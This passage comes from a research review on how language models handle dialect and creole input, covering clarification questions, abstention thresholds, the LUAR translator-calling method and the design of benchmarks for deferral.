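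Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked more often but was worse at choosing when to ask. On the same set of about 480 descriptions, its first-round accuracy was 77% overall and 78% on those it asked about. The 24% of descriptions it asked about included about 23% of its errors, as would be expected if it had asked at random. On the full dataset it did slightly better than random. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, even though it was wrong nearly half the time.

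One of the researchers then answered the larger Qwen model's 116 questions. Only 42% were relevant to the task. Many of the others were generic, such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" In those cases, the researcher gave a clearer description instead. With the replies, the model's accuracy on these items fell from 77.6% to 74.1%, a difference of about four items that could easily be chance. Its confidence rose slightly.

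Under the asking rule, a question is worth the user's effort only if the reply makes the system more accurate. Here the replies did not improve accuracy, even though an expert gave helpful answers in standard English, so asking would not have been worthwhile even if it had taken the user no time. A model that asks a Jamaican Creole speaker to rephrase would also have to understand the new wording.

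### Whether confidence affects decisions

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* concludes that low confidence causes models to decline questions. Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify the risk.

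The causal evidence comes mainly from an experiment on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They then added or subtracted the average difference between the two groups while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without this intervention, the model declined 28.2% of them. The strongest shift towards high confidence lowered that share to 7.0%, and the strongest shift towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. Accuracy on the answered questions varied only between 53.7% and 59.2%, so the intervention mainly changed whether the model answered.

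The two studies gave their models different instructions. In the steering experiment, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a separate test, the models were given the exact level of confidence they needed to answer. Wang and colleagues told their models only how right, wrong and declined answers would be scored, so the models had to work out the confidence threshold themselves. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

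The choice of wording and models also mattered in the causal study. Gemma hardly ever declined to answer under the first version of the threshold instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that worked. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions. The study therefore shows that confidence can determine whether a model declines, but not that models usually decline when they should.

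The measures of confidence differed too. Wang and colleagues used models' stated confidence, and they acknowledge that a model's internal probability might match its decisions better. In the causal study, which used both measures, the two were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, but each helped to predict when a model would decline.

The findings are compatible. A model might decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below 40%, and keep that threshold whether a mistake loses one point or a hundred. Its decisions would then depend on its confidence but not on the penalty. The studies tested different models, though, so a fair comparison would give the same models the same questions under both kinds of instructions.

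Neither result helps much when a model misunderstands without noticing. Gemma's internal activity at the end of the question barely predicted its later confidence. The activity became predictive only after the model had read the answer options, so it may reflect how clearly one option stands out rather than whether the model has understood the question. If a model thinks "She BIN married" means the marriage is over, "no" will stand out clearly as the answer to whether she is married now.

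Instruction tuning could make this worse. Huang and colleagues found that it raised models' confidence in Yoruba without improving their accuracy. If a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, it should decline fewer Yoruba questions after tuning, even though it understands them no better.

### The user's ambiguity and the model's ignorance

Because an ambiguous message and an unfamiliar dialect need different remedies, a model that notices a problem also needs to identify its source.

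Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “I Don’t Know”*, tested whether models can tell flawed questions from questions beyond their ability. Some of their questions have no single answer, such as how many metres James runs in a week of sprints when the length of a sprint isn't given. Others are clear but very hard to answer without tools. Models could answer, report that the question was flawed or report that it was beyond their ability. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which are high when a model recognises most cases of one kind and rarely confuses them with the other. "Own limits" covers only clear questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

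| Model | Knowledge, flawed question | Knowledge, own limits | Reasoning, flawed question | Reasoning, own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning trace | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning trace | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

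On knowledge questions, all 18 models in the study were better at recognising flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. On reasoning questions, six of the models were better at recognising their own limits. The reasoning test may have been easier than it looks, because a model could have told the flawed questions from the clear ones by difficulty alone. The flawed questions were mostly school problems with a number missing, while the clear ones were at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad.

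A model that treats its own failure to understand as a flaw in the question would serve dialect speakers badly. It might tell someone who wrote a clear sentence in Nigerian Pidgin that the message was ambiguous and ask them to rephrase it. The speaker might then write a version that the model understands no better, when a translator could have solved the problem without asking the speaker anything.

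The findings on ambiguity in standard English should apply best when the model knows both meanings of a dialect sentence. Without the stress on "been" marked, "She been married" is ambiguous to a reader who knows African American English. A model that knows the dialect would be in much the same position as one reading "Who played Annie?", and Su and Cardie's results suggest that it would probably pick a meaning without asking. A model that knows only the standard meaning would not detect the ambiguity, so rewarding it for asking about ambiguous questions would not help it with this sentence.

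### The burden of repeated questions

In conversation, people ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds, according to research that Ali and colleagues cite. But an assistant that asks whenever it has trouble understanding will ask dialect and creole speakers more often. Suppose it asks for clarification on 5% of messages in standard English and 30% of those in Jamaican Creole. Over ten messages, a standard English user has a 40% chance of getting at least one question, while a creole speaker has a 97% chance and will get three on average.

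Most misreadings also affect the same people, so the useful comparison is between asking them and misreading them. Suppose a dialect speaker sends 100 messages and the assistant misreads 20. It asks about 17 of the misread messages and 12 of those it understood. A correct answer adds 1 point and each question subtracts 0.4. The table shows how the total value for this speaker depends on the penalty for a mistake and on how many of the 17 misreadings the speaker's replies correct.

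| Penalty for a mistake | Never asks | Asks, replies correct all 17 | Asks, replies correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 73.4 | 30.9 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 84.7 | 74.0 |

When mistakes have serious consequences, as they might with payments or couriers, asking is much better than never asking, even if many questions are unnecessary and half the necessary ones fail. In small talk, poor replies are enough to make asking slightly worse. These totals assume the tenth question is no more annoying than the first, which is doubtful. They also leave out speakers who give up on the assistant or feel they have to switch to standard English.

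Repeated questions about the same message quickly become less useful. Each question deducts 0.4 points, so if the system can tell when a reply has settled the matter and otherwise declines to answer, another question is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. With a 90% chance each time, the system needs 1.1 questions on average and the exchange is worth 0.56 points, compared with two questions and 0.2 points at a 50% chance. A system that has already failed to understand one rephrasing should probably call a translator or a person who knows the variety.

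A clarifying question is easier to answer when it states what the assistant understood. "Could you rephrase that?" makes the speaker reword the sentence without knowing which part was unclear. If the assistant asks "So she isn't married any more?", the speaker can answer in one word. The assistant doesn't need to know what stressed *BIN* means to ask this, because it only has to state its own reading. At George Zimmerman's trial, the court reporter only had to repeat "Second later?" for Rachel Jeantel to make her meaning clear.

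## Training models to defer when they do not understand

Prompts that tell a confused model to call a translator work badly, even when the model's reasoning trace contains doubts about the wording. Kang and colleagues instead trained a reasoning model to call a translator when it would probably fail without one, using a method called LUAR (Language Understanding Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning). LUAR also worked on two languages that were not included in training, but they did not test it on a dialect or a creole.

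### How LUAR decides that a translation would help

The training questions are English maths problems that GPT-4.1 translated into Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The model attempts each translated question eight times. In four attempts it works directly from the question, and in the other four it also gets the original English text at the start of its reasoning trace. If d is the share of correct direct attempts and t the share of correct attempts with the English text, the label is

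u = 1 if t ≥ d + 0.5, and u = 0 otherwise.

Translation therefore counts as useful if it adds at least two correct answers out of four. A question that the model solves once directly and three times with the English text gets u = 1. If the model solves it three times directly and four times with the English text, u is 0.

The label measures whether English helps, which can happen even when the model understood the question, since some models may reason better from English text. With so few attempts, chance also affects the label. A model with a 50% chance of solving a question, whether or not it is in English, would still produce a label of 1 about 14% of the time.

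### Supervised training and rewards

LUAR starts with supervised training on the model's own correct solutions. If the English text improved the model's results by even one attempt out of four, the model learns from a solution that includes a translator call. Otherwise it learns from a direct solution. Every call follows the same script, in which the model remarks that parts of the question are hard to understand and then requests a translation. Because the remark is partly a learned formula, it is weaker evidence of real confusion than it would be in a model without this training.

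Reinforcement learning then teaches the model when to call the translator. The model answers each question eight times, choosing each time whether to call it, and earns a reward that depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct after a translator call, u = 1 | 1.1 |
| Correct without a call | 1 |
| Correct after a translator call, u = 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with or without a call | 0 |

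A setting called γ, which is 0.1 here, controls both the bonus and the penalty. They apply only if some of the eight attempts used the translator and others did not.

Suppose that u is 1 for a Swahili question. The model calls the translator in five attempts and gets four of them right, and it gets one of the three direct attempts right. The rewards are four of 1.1, one of 1 and three of 0, with an average of 0.675 and a standard deviation of 0.52. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

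- correct with a call: (1.1 − 0.675)/0.52 ≈ +0.81
- correct without a call: (1 − 0.675)/0.52 ≈ +0.62
- wrong: (0 − 0.675)/0.52 ≈ −1.29

Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Getting the answer right matters much more than how the model got there.

The penalty for needless calls is also small. If a model solves a question 75% of the time directly and 100% of the time with a translation, u is 0, but calling the translator still earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.75 for answering directly. The penalty makes answering directly the better choice only when translation improves accuracy very little.

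### Results in languages with and without training data

Kang and colleagues tested LUAR on maths at three levels of difficulty and on science exam questions, in ten languages. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results as percentages, averaged over the four tests. Selective Translation, their earlier method, uses a separate detector to decide which questions to translate.

| Method | Accuracy | Questions translated |
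|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.93 | 0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.97 | 0 |
| Selective Translation | 52.68 | 35.5 |
| LUAR | 54.39 | 20.3 |
| Translating everything | 55.39 | 100 |

LUAR got about 90% of the benefit of full translation while translating a fifth of the questions. Part of its gain probably comes from training that improved its maths, since the full-translation model had no additional training. On the hardest maths problems, LUAR scored 28.3% and full translation scored 24.2%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, LUAR averaged about 54.3% over the four tests, while Selective Translation, which uses a separate detector, averaged 55.2%. Training the decision into the model therefore does not always beat using a separate detector.

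The gains came mainly from languages that the original model understood poorly. The next table shows percentage accuracy on the school-level maths problems. Of these languages, only Swahili was in LUAR's training data.

| Language | Original model | LUAR | Translating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 32.5 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| Zulu | 8.0 | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
| Telugu | 66.7 | 68.0 | 81.9 |
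| Bengali | 82.9 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Korean | 89.6 | 86.7 | 90.9 |

The result in Zulu is impressive for a language the model had never practised on. But GPT-4.1 had produced the Zulu and Yoruba maths problems and also translated them back during the test, which may make translation look more reliable than it would be on text that people wrote. On the science questions, whose translations human reviewers had checked, LUAR raised accuracy from 41.0% to 65.2% in Zulu but only from 42.3% to 46.7% in Yoruba. Translating every Yoruba question gave 64.3%, so the translator worked but the model did not call it often enough.

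LUAR's use of the translator depended heavily on the language. Kang and colleagues identified questions that the original Qwen3-4B solved in all four attempts with the English text and in none without it. In Swahili, LUAR called the translator for 98% of these questions, but also for 80% of those the original model could reliably solve directly. It was more selective in Yoruba, calling the translator for 61% of the questions that needed it and 23% of those that did not. In Arabic, Thai, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Telugu combined, LUAR called the translator for two of the 66 questions that the model could solve only with a translation.

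That is a bad sign for dialects. A model understands most of what a speaker of African American English writes and occasionally misreads a sentence, which is much closer to how it handles Korean or Bengali than Zulu. LUAR seems to have learned to recognise languages it understands poorly overall, but hardly learned to catch occasional misreadings in a language it handles well.

The researchers also compared four ways of training the model. Supervised training alone gave an average accuracy of 50.5%. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers raised this to 53.1%, but the model called the translator more and more as training went on. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every successful call, useful or not, discouraged calls and left accuracy at 50.3%. With LUAR's reward, which depends on the label, accuracy reached 54.4% and the model chose more accurately when to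 call. Most of the improvement came from the translator and from rewarding correct answers, and the label added a little over one point.

### When there is no reliable translator

LUAR is hard to use for a creole or a local dialect mainly because it needs a translator that understands the variety better than the model does. In training, every call to the translator returned the original English problem, so the model never received a bad translation and could not learn to doubt one. With a weak translator for Jamaican Creole, the model would carry the translator's mistakes into its reasoning, as in Selective Translation.

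A developer could calculate the labels with the real translator's output instead of a perfect translation. The model would then learn to avoid calls that don't help, but it would have to answer directly instead, because LUAR doesn't reward declining or asking. Declining would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model would lose nothing by guessing. Kang and colleagues mention abstention only as a possible extension.

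LUAR's training also needs questions with checkable answers and correct English versions. These are easy to get for maths problems that were originally written in English. For everyday messages in Jamaican Creole, speakers would have to write the messages and record what they meant.

### Rewarding a question to the speaker

If no translator is reliable, the model could learn to ask the speaker instead. This adaptation of LUAR is a proposal that Kang and colleagues did not test. The label could come from a comparison like LUAR's, between four attempts to act on the message alone and four made after the speaker has answered a question about it.

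Keeping LUAR's reward unchanged would be a mistake. Suppose a model acts correctly on 25% of a certain kind of message when it acts immediately, and on 60% when it asks a question and gets a reply first. The improvement is below 0.5, so a correct action after a question gets a reward of 0.9. The average reward is then 0.54 for asking and 0.25 for acting immediately. The model would learn to ask and then act on its new reading every time, although 40% of those readings would be wrong.

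A safer reward would use the penalties from the asking rule. With a penalty of 4 for a mistake and 0.4 for a question, the rewards are as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a question | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| After a question | 0.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 |

For the same messages, acting immediately is worth −2.75, and asking first and then always acting is worth −1.40, so the model should decline. If replies raised accuracy to 95%, as in the earlier example, asking would be the best choice. The model would therefore learn to ask only when it can use the reply.

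Training would need many replies, which should come from speakers of the variety. A language model playing the user would probably reply in standard English and make the exchange too easy. To reduce the work, speakers could write down once what each training message means in standard English. When the model asks "So she isn't married any more?" about "She BIN married", a program could compare that reading with the recorded meaning and answer no. This would train the model to check its reading with short questions, but not to understand longer replies in dialect.

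### Training a model to decline

Declining is easier to train than asking, because asking needs a reply. TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, because its expected score is then higher than the 0 it would get for declining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, examined what models learn from such rewards. They compared TruthRL with a simple confidence threshold on the original model, using three models and three sets of factual questions, and set the threshold so that both systems answered the same number of questions. TruthRL made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, but it was no better at choosing which ones to decline. The original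 model got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and the best threshold in the comparison matched that figure.

The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold afterwards. When both systems answered the same share of questions, the threshold approach had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average. The threshold could also still be adjusted. TruthRL's answering rate barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining. This would be a serious drawback for a system that needs to be more cautious with some dialects than others.

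These results support teaching a model the dialect and leaving the decision to defer to separate software. But the tests used factual questions, and the best threshold in the comparison with TruthRL relied on semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. Like agreement across languages, it is better at detecting missing facts than at detecting a misreading that the model repeats every time.

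In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning, so that training improves the model's performance on the questions it chooses to answer. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and medical concepts, they report that the model abstains better than standard baselines while keeping accuracy high. None of these tests distinguishes questions the model misread from those it understood but could not answer.

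### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, leave the model as it is and change the prompt. They ask for a confidence score, state the payoffs for answering and declining, and add five principles about honesty and evidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

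After each refusal, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether declining had prevented an error. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the time. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. When plainly instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% of questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, so stating the payoffs avoided some extreme caution.

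GPT-5 mini still answered too often for the stated payoffs. Only 64.5% of its answers were correct, so it earned an average of 0.29 points per answer, less than the 0.4 points for declining. Applying a threshold to GPT-5 mini's confidence scores did slightly better with the same number of answers. But averaged over three models, I-CALM beat the best such threshold by 28.7% on a measure that subtracts the share of correct answers withheld from the share of errors caught.

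The researchers found that the reward for declining to answer had the strongest effect of the prompt's three parts. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising the penalty for mistakes hardly changed models' behavior. Rewarding "I don't know" may work better than penalizing mistakes, although the two studies differed in other ways.

### Feedback in other languages

In an earlier method, the model criticises its own answer in several languages before deciding whether to decline. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the multilingual model Aya-13B, on questions machine-translated from English into 26 other languages, seven of which had little training text. According to a follow-up study, *CausalAbstain* (2025), feedback in related languages helped the models identify gaps in their knowledge but can also be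 misleading. The follow-up method therefore estimates how much the feedback in each language affects the decision, ignores feedback that has little effect, and takes a vote across languages.

The method was designed for cases where a model lacks knowledge. Among the languages related to Jamaican Creole, English has the most text, but it is also the source of many of the misreadings, so the feedback may well repeat them.

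### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Operators can also choose a confidence threshold that limits the error rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method called CIC. It needs a set of test questions with known answers and works in four steps:

1. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
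2. For each candidate threshold, software counts the test questions that the model would answer, n, and the share of those answers that are wrong.
3. It adds a safety margin to that share, because a small sample may look good by luck.
4. It chooses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the total at or below the acceptable rate.

The simplest margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the total is 6% + 3.9% = 9.9%, and the threshold passes. With 30 wrong out of 500 the error rate is the same, but the margin is 5.5% and the threshold fails. A more exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 8% in the smaller sample, which passes. (These figures are for a single threshold, and testing several requires a correction.)

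Llama 3.1 8B originally got 11.5% of its answers wrong on the TriviaQA trivia questions. With an error limit of 5% and the more exact margin, it answered 72% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. Vicuna 7B was wrong on 41% of a set of common-sense questions, and the method found no threshold that met the 5% limit. If the same happened with a dialect, the operator would know to send messages in that dialect to a person.

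### Why a guarantee may fail on dialect input

The guarantee holds only if future messages come from the same distribution as the test questions. If an operator sets the threshold using standard English, the guarantee does not cover Jamaican Creole, where the same confidence score may come with many more errors.

Adding some dialect to the test set does not solve the problem. Suppose that 95% of the answered test messages are in standard English, with an error rate of 8%, and 5% are in a dialect, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 9.6%, so with enough test data the system can pass a 10% limit while getting 40% of its answers to dialect speakers wrong.

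*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a threshold set on 1,000 English items and meant to ensure 95% reliability. A decision model called Laya met that target in only one of 51 other language versions, Japanese, and in six after fine-tuning. Calibration error stayed low throughout, so it did not reveal the failures.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* found that the error rate among accepted requests stayed below 9% in every language, but users of languages other than English got fewer automatic answers. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna passed the threshold on 59% of English requests and 27% of Javanese ones. For example, it correctly understood a Javanese question about the time but gave that reading a probability of only 0.30. A dialect speaker could likewise be asked repeatedly to clarify messages that the system had understood.

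*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) provides the closest evidence on creoles and dialects. It tested a simple classifier, not a large language model, that sorted African news by topic. The classifier kept every topic above a probability threshold and labelled an article automatically if only one topic remained. The threshold was meant to keep the right topic for 90% of articles. A shared threshold achieved this on average, but it kept the right topic for only 77.5% of Somali articles. The figure for Nigerian Pidgin was 96.4%, so a shared threshold does not always serve creoles worst.

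Separate thresholds fixed the problem for news, and 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough. But they did not always work on a second task, judging whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers set the thresholds on one official batch of tweets and tested them on another, the classifier kept the right label for 84.8% of the tweets in Nigerian Pidgin and Algerian Arabic and 79.8% of those in Moroccan Arabic. After they mixed the batches at random, all three reached 90%. Two collections of text with the same language label can evidently differ enough to break a guarantee, so a threshold set on BBC Pidgin might well fail on the Naija that people write to each other.

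### Deferring compared with understanding more

Developers could also reduce misunderstandings by teaching models the dialect. Zhang and colleagues give an equation that puts both approaches on one scale:

error rate = r/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r is the error rate if the system answers everything, and c is the share of messages it answers. A is the net number of errors that better answering removes per message answered. D is the share of unanswered messages that the original model would have got wrong.

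Suppose a model misreads 40 of 100 dialect messages and the system answers 70. If 24 of the 30 unanswered messages were misread, 16 errors remain, and 22.9% of the answers are wrong. If training also corrects 10 of those 16 misreadings, only 6 errors remain, or 8.6%. To reach the same error rate by deferral alone, the system would have to withhold answers to at least 35 of the 40 misread messages and only a few of the others.

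Bafna and colleagues tried to teach translation models a family of creoles without any text in most of them. They systematically changed the sounds, endings and grammatical words in Haitian Creole text to create artificial relatives, then trained the models to translate these into English. On eight other French-related creoles that the models handled poorly, this raised M2M's average BLEU score from 5.9 to 8.6 and Aya-23's from 7.3 to 10.8. Training on ordinary Haitian text gave gains of only 0.9 and 2.3 points, so the artificial variation helped. The scores are still very low, and such a poor translator would be of little use to a system like LUAR.

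*Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita, 2026) applied a similar idea to speech. A language model rewrote standard sentences in a dialect, and a standard-language voice program read the rewritten sentences aloud. The table shows how well the trained models translated real dialect speech into English, in BLEU points. The German recordings were in Swiss dialects.

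| Additional training speech | Japanese | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| Synthetic standard speech | 25.4 | 31.6 | 11.7 |
| Synthetic dialect speech | 26.2 | 32.5 | 11.7 |
| Synthetic dialect speech, with a standard version first | 28.3 | 30.7 | 16.4 |

The dialect rewriting itself raised scores by less than a point in Japanese and German and did not raise them in Chinese. Having the model write the sentence in the standard language before translating it helped much more in Japanese and Chinese, but lowered the German score. The standard-language version could also help with deferral, because an assistant could show it to the speaker and ask whether it is right.

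Better comprehension can make the remaining errors harder to notice. Before additional training, Bafna and colleagues' models often copied unfamiliar creole words into the English translation, where a reader could see that something had gone wrong. A model that has learned to guess from resemblance will probably leave fewer untranslated words when it guesses wrong. In one Japanese test, a speaker from Tsugaru said that a red smartphone might be nice too. The model trained on synthetic dialect translated this as "Maybe it's okay if it's an iPhone."

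## How to test deferral on dialects and creoles

If a test scores only answers, a model can lose points for asking what a speaker meant. A test of deferral has to record whether the model understood each message, whether it deferred, and whether the speaker's reply helped. No published test seems to do all of this for a dialect or a creole, although researchers have tried most of the parts separately.

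### The Bengali benchmark

*Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 19 open models answered the same questions in standard Bengali and in nine regional dialects. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 400 questions in standard Bengali, using fixed templates such as what a term means or how two things differ. Another language model translated most of them into the dialects, and native speakers corrected the translations.

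A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each tested model's answer to the dialect question against its answer to the standard question, and people re-examined the ratings made with lower confidence. An answer could earn up to 10 points: 3 for understanding the question, 2.5 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 1.5 for clarity and 1 for length. Because the scores are relative, a model that is equally wrong in both varieties loses no points.

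The average score was 7.68 for the Tangail dialect, which is close to the standard, and 5.44 for the Chittagong dialect, which is far from it. Larger models did not always score higher. On the Chittagong dialect, gpt-oss-20b scored 8.32 and the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 5.12.

Under the judge's instructions, a fluent misreading can score higher than a sensible request for clarification. A reply that "addresses wrong topic, or asks for clarification" gets 1 out of 5 for comprehension, and a refusal gets zero on everything. A reply that is loosely related to the question but misses its main point gets 2 for comprehension. If it is also clear and of a suitable length, its total is at least 1.2 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.7, even with nothing for correctness or completeness. An equally clear clarification request would get 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1, plus up to 1 point for length.

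The rule is reasonable for the benchmark's purpose of measuring how much comprehension a model loses in dialect, because a model that has to ask has understood less than one that can answer. But a developer who used these scores to choose an assistant would tend to pick one that guesses. The scores also don't measure how willing the models are to ask, because nobody could reply to their questions and the published example prompt tells the model to give only the answer.

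### Matched items

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) compared models' accuracy on separate collections of idioms from Quebec and from France, so a difference in accuracy could come from the idioms chosen. A better test would put the same request to an assistant in both the standard variety and the dialect.

Different readings of each item should also lead the assistant to take different actions. The table gives some possible items. The Arabic word comes from Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy's *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025), and the Jamaican sentence from *JamPatoisNLI* (2022), a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another.

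| Message | Meaning | Likely misreading | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue be at the grocery store" (African American English) | Sue is often there | Sue is there now | Sends a courier to the shop |
| "À don go" (Nigerian Pidgin) | I have gone | I don't go | Cancels the trip |
| *māshi*, in reply to a proposed booking (Egyptian Arabic) | Okay | Walking | Looks up a walking route |
| "Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi" (Jamaican Creole) | I'm eating the food that they gave me | None obvious | Guesses |

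Only the Jamaican message contains obviously unfamiliar words. A test made up mostly of such messages would probably overstate how often models notice a problem, so it should include plenty of messages with and without such words, with separate results for each.

The test also needs messages that use the familiar words in their standard meaning. Otherwise a model could score well by asking a question whenever it sees *been*. Every message should use ordinary spelling and give enough context for a speaker of the dialect to understand forms such as stressed *BIN*.

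For a creole continuum, researchers could write each message in several versions, from the deepest creole to standard English. *JamPatoisNLI* gives a middle version of its sentence, "Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi", as well as the standard English one. A model might ask for clarification most often with the deepest creole, where it can detect unknown words, but make most of its unnoticed mistakes with the middle versions. A single score for "Jamaican Creole" would hide that pattern.

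### Rule-generated text and natural text

The cheapest way to get dialect text is to have software apply grammatical rules to standard sentences. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) did this with requests to email assistants, using Indian, Nigerian, Black South African and colloquial Singapore English (some linguists class the last as a creole). GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of questions about an email archive correctly in the original wording, and its accuracy was 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points lower in the four varieties. On a set of tasks that required tools, its success rate was 52.7% in the original wording. That rate fell by 14.7 points in Indian English but did not fall in Black South African English.

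Across the four varieties, accuracy on the archive questions fell by 3.0 points on average, but the share of searches that found the right email fell by only 0.9 points. Most of the drop evidently came from the assistant doing worse with emails it had already found.

To keep the items matched, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reject any rewritten request that seemed to ask for something different. This suits their purpose, but a test of deferral shouldn't copy it. If the judge model misreads a dialect form in the same way as the model under test, it may throw out the items that would reveal a misunderstanding.

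Rules can also produce sentences that nobody would write. Oh and colleagues found that one earlier method, which combined rules with a language model, turned a question about bed linen into the supposedly Irish English "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?" Their Irish annotators called *thou* archaic. Other errors change the meaning. One set of guidelines illustrated a rule about tenses by turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", and models that followed it learned to drop expressions of time. If an assistant responded to such a message by asking "When?", it would be behaving well, but the test would count the question as needless.

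Dialect text seems to be harder for models when people write it than when rules generate it. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 maths, logic, coding and planning problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the standard versions to 71.6% on the rewritten ones. When the researchers instead added dialect grammar by rule, the accuracy of the models they tested fell less, even with as many dialect features as the rules could add. The speakers had changed whole phrases, such as replacing "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", and the rules did not cover these changes.

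Some of that extra loss may not be a failure of comprehension. On the planning problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, but only from 76.2% to 66.2% when it was told to work step by step. Prompting explains much of the gap, as it did with the maths problems that Gupta and colleagues used. A speaker's rewrite can also lose information, since "wrap it up" is less precise than "encode the answer".

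The forms of interest are rare in recorded conversation, the most natural source of examples. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist label 500 turns from interviews with speakers of African American English, and only 14 contained habitual *be*. At that rate, finding 100 examples would require labeling about 3,600 turns, few of which would resemble a request to an assistant.

A practical compromise is to give speakers a situation, perhaps in pictures, and have them write a request in their own words. Someone else can then write the standard version. Rule-generated text would still be useful for trying out the test cheaply, and a small set of real messages could show whether the results hold in actual use.

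Developers should not use the same rules for training and testing, because doing so can greatly inflate scores. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) trained models to write Korean regional dialects from rule-generated examples and scored them with a list of dialect words. When the training rules could produce the words on the list, the generated examples yielded 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect did. When Han removed those words from the rules, the figure fell to 8.1%, while measures that did not depend on the list hardly changed. A model trained to ask a question when it sees certain dialect words could likewise score well on those words and miss all the others.

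### When speakers disagree

Native speakers have to decide what each test item means, but researchers can't tell from a variety's name which speakers to ask. Keleg and colleagues had 33 people from 11 Arab countries judge 978 dialect tweets, and found that 56% could have come from more than one region and 12% from all five regions. The same written sentence may also mean different things in different places. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with the Bengali dialects of Chittagong and Noakhali, where annotators disagreed mainly about which dialect a sentence belonged to.

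The safest reference for what a message means is its writer, who can record the meaning and where they learned the variety. Several other speakers from the same area should then explain the message without seeing that record. If they all agree with the writer, the message is clear. If they are divided, it belongs in a separate set of ambiguous messages, where asking for clarification is reasonable even for a model that knows the dialect well. Sami and colleagues had only one annotator for the Barishal dialect, so they could not check whether annotators disagreed.

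Researchers who relate errors to distance from the standard should choose carefully who rates that distance. For Arabic sentences acceptable in both Morocco and Saudi Arabia, Moroccan raters gave scores that were on average 0.29 lower than Saudi raters' scores, on a scale from 0 (standard) to 1 (highly dialectal). There were only three raters per country, so some of this difference may reflect individual habits.

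### Establishing that the model misunderstood

A model may defer needlessly on a message it understood, so the test has to check whether it understood both the messages it deferred on and the ones it answered. Researchers can run each item again with no option to defer, as Zong and colleagues did when they made models guess after declining. Models' responses vary from run to run, so it is better to repeat the test several times.

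There are at least three ways to judge understanding, and each can err in both directions.

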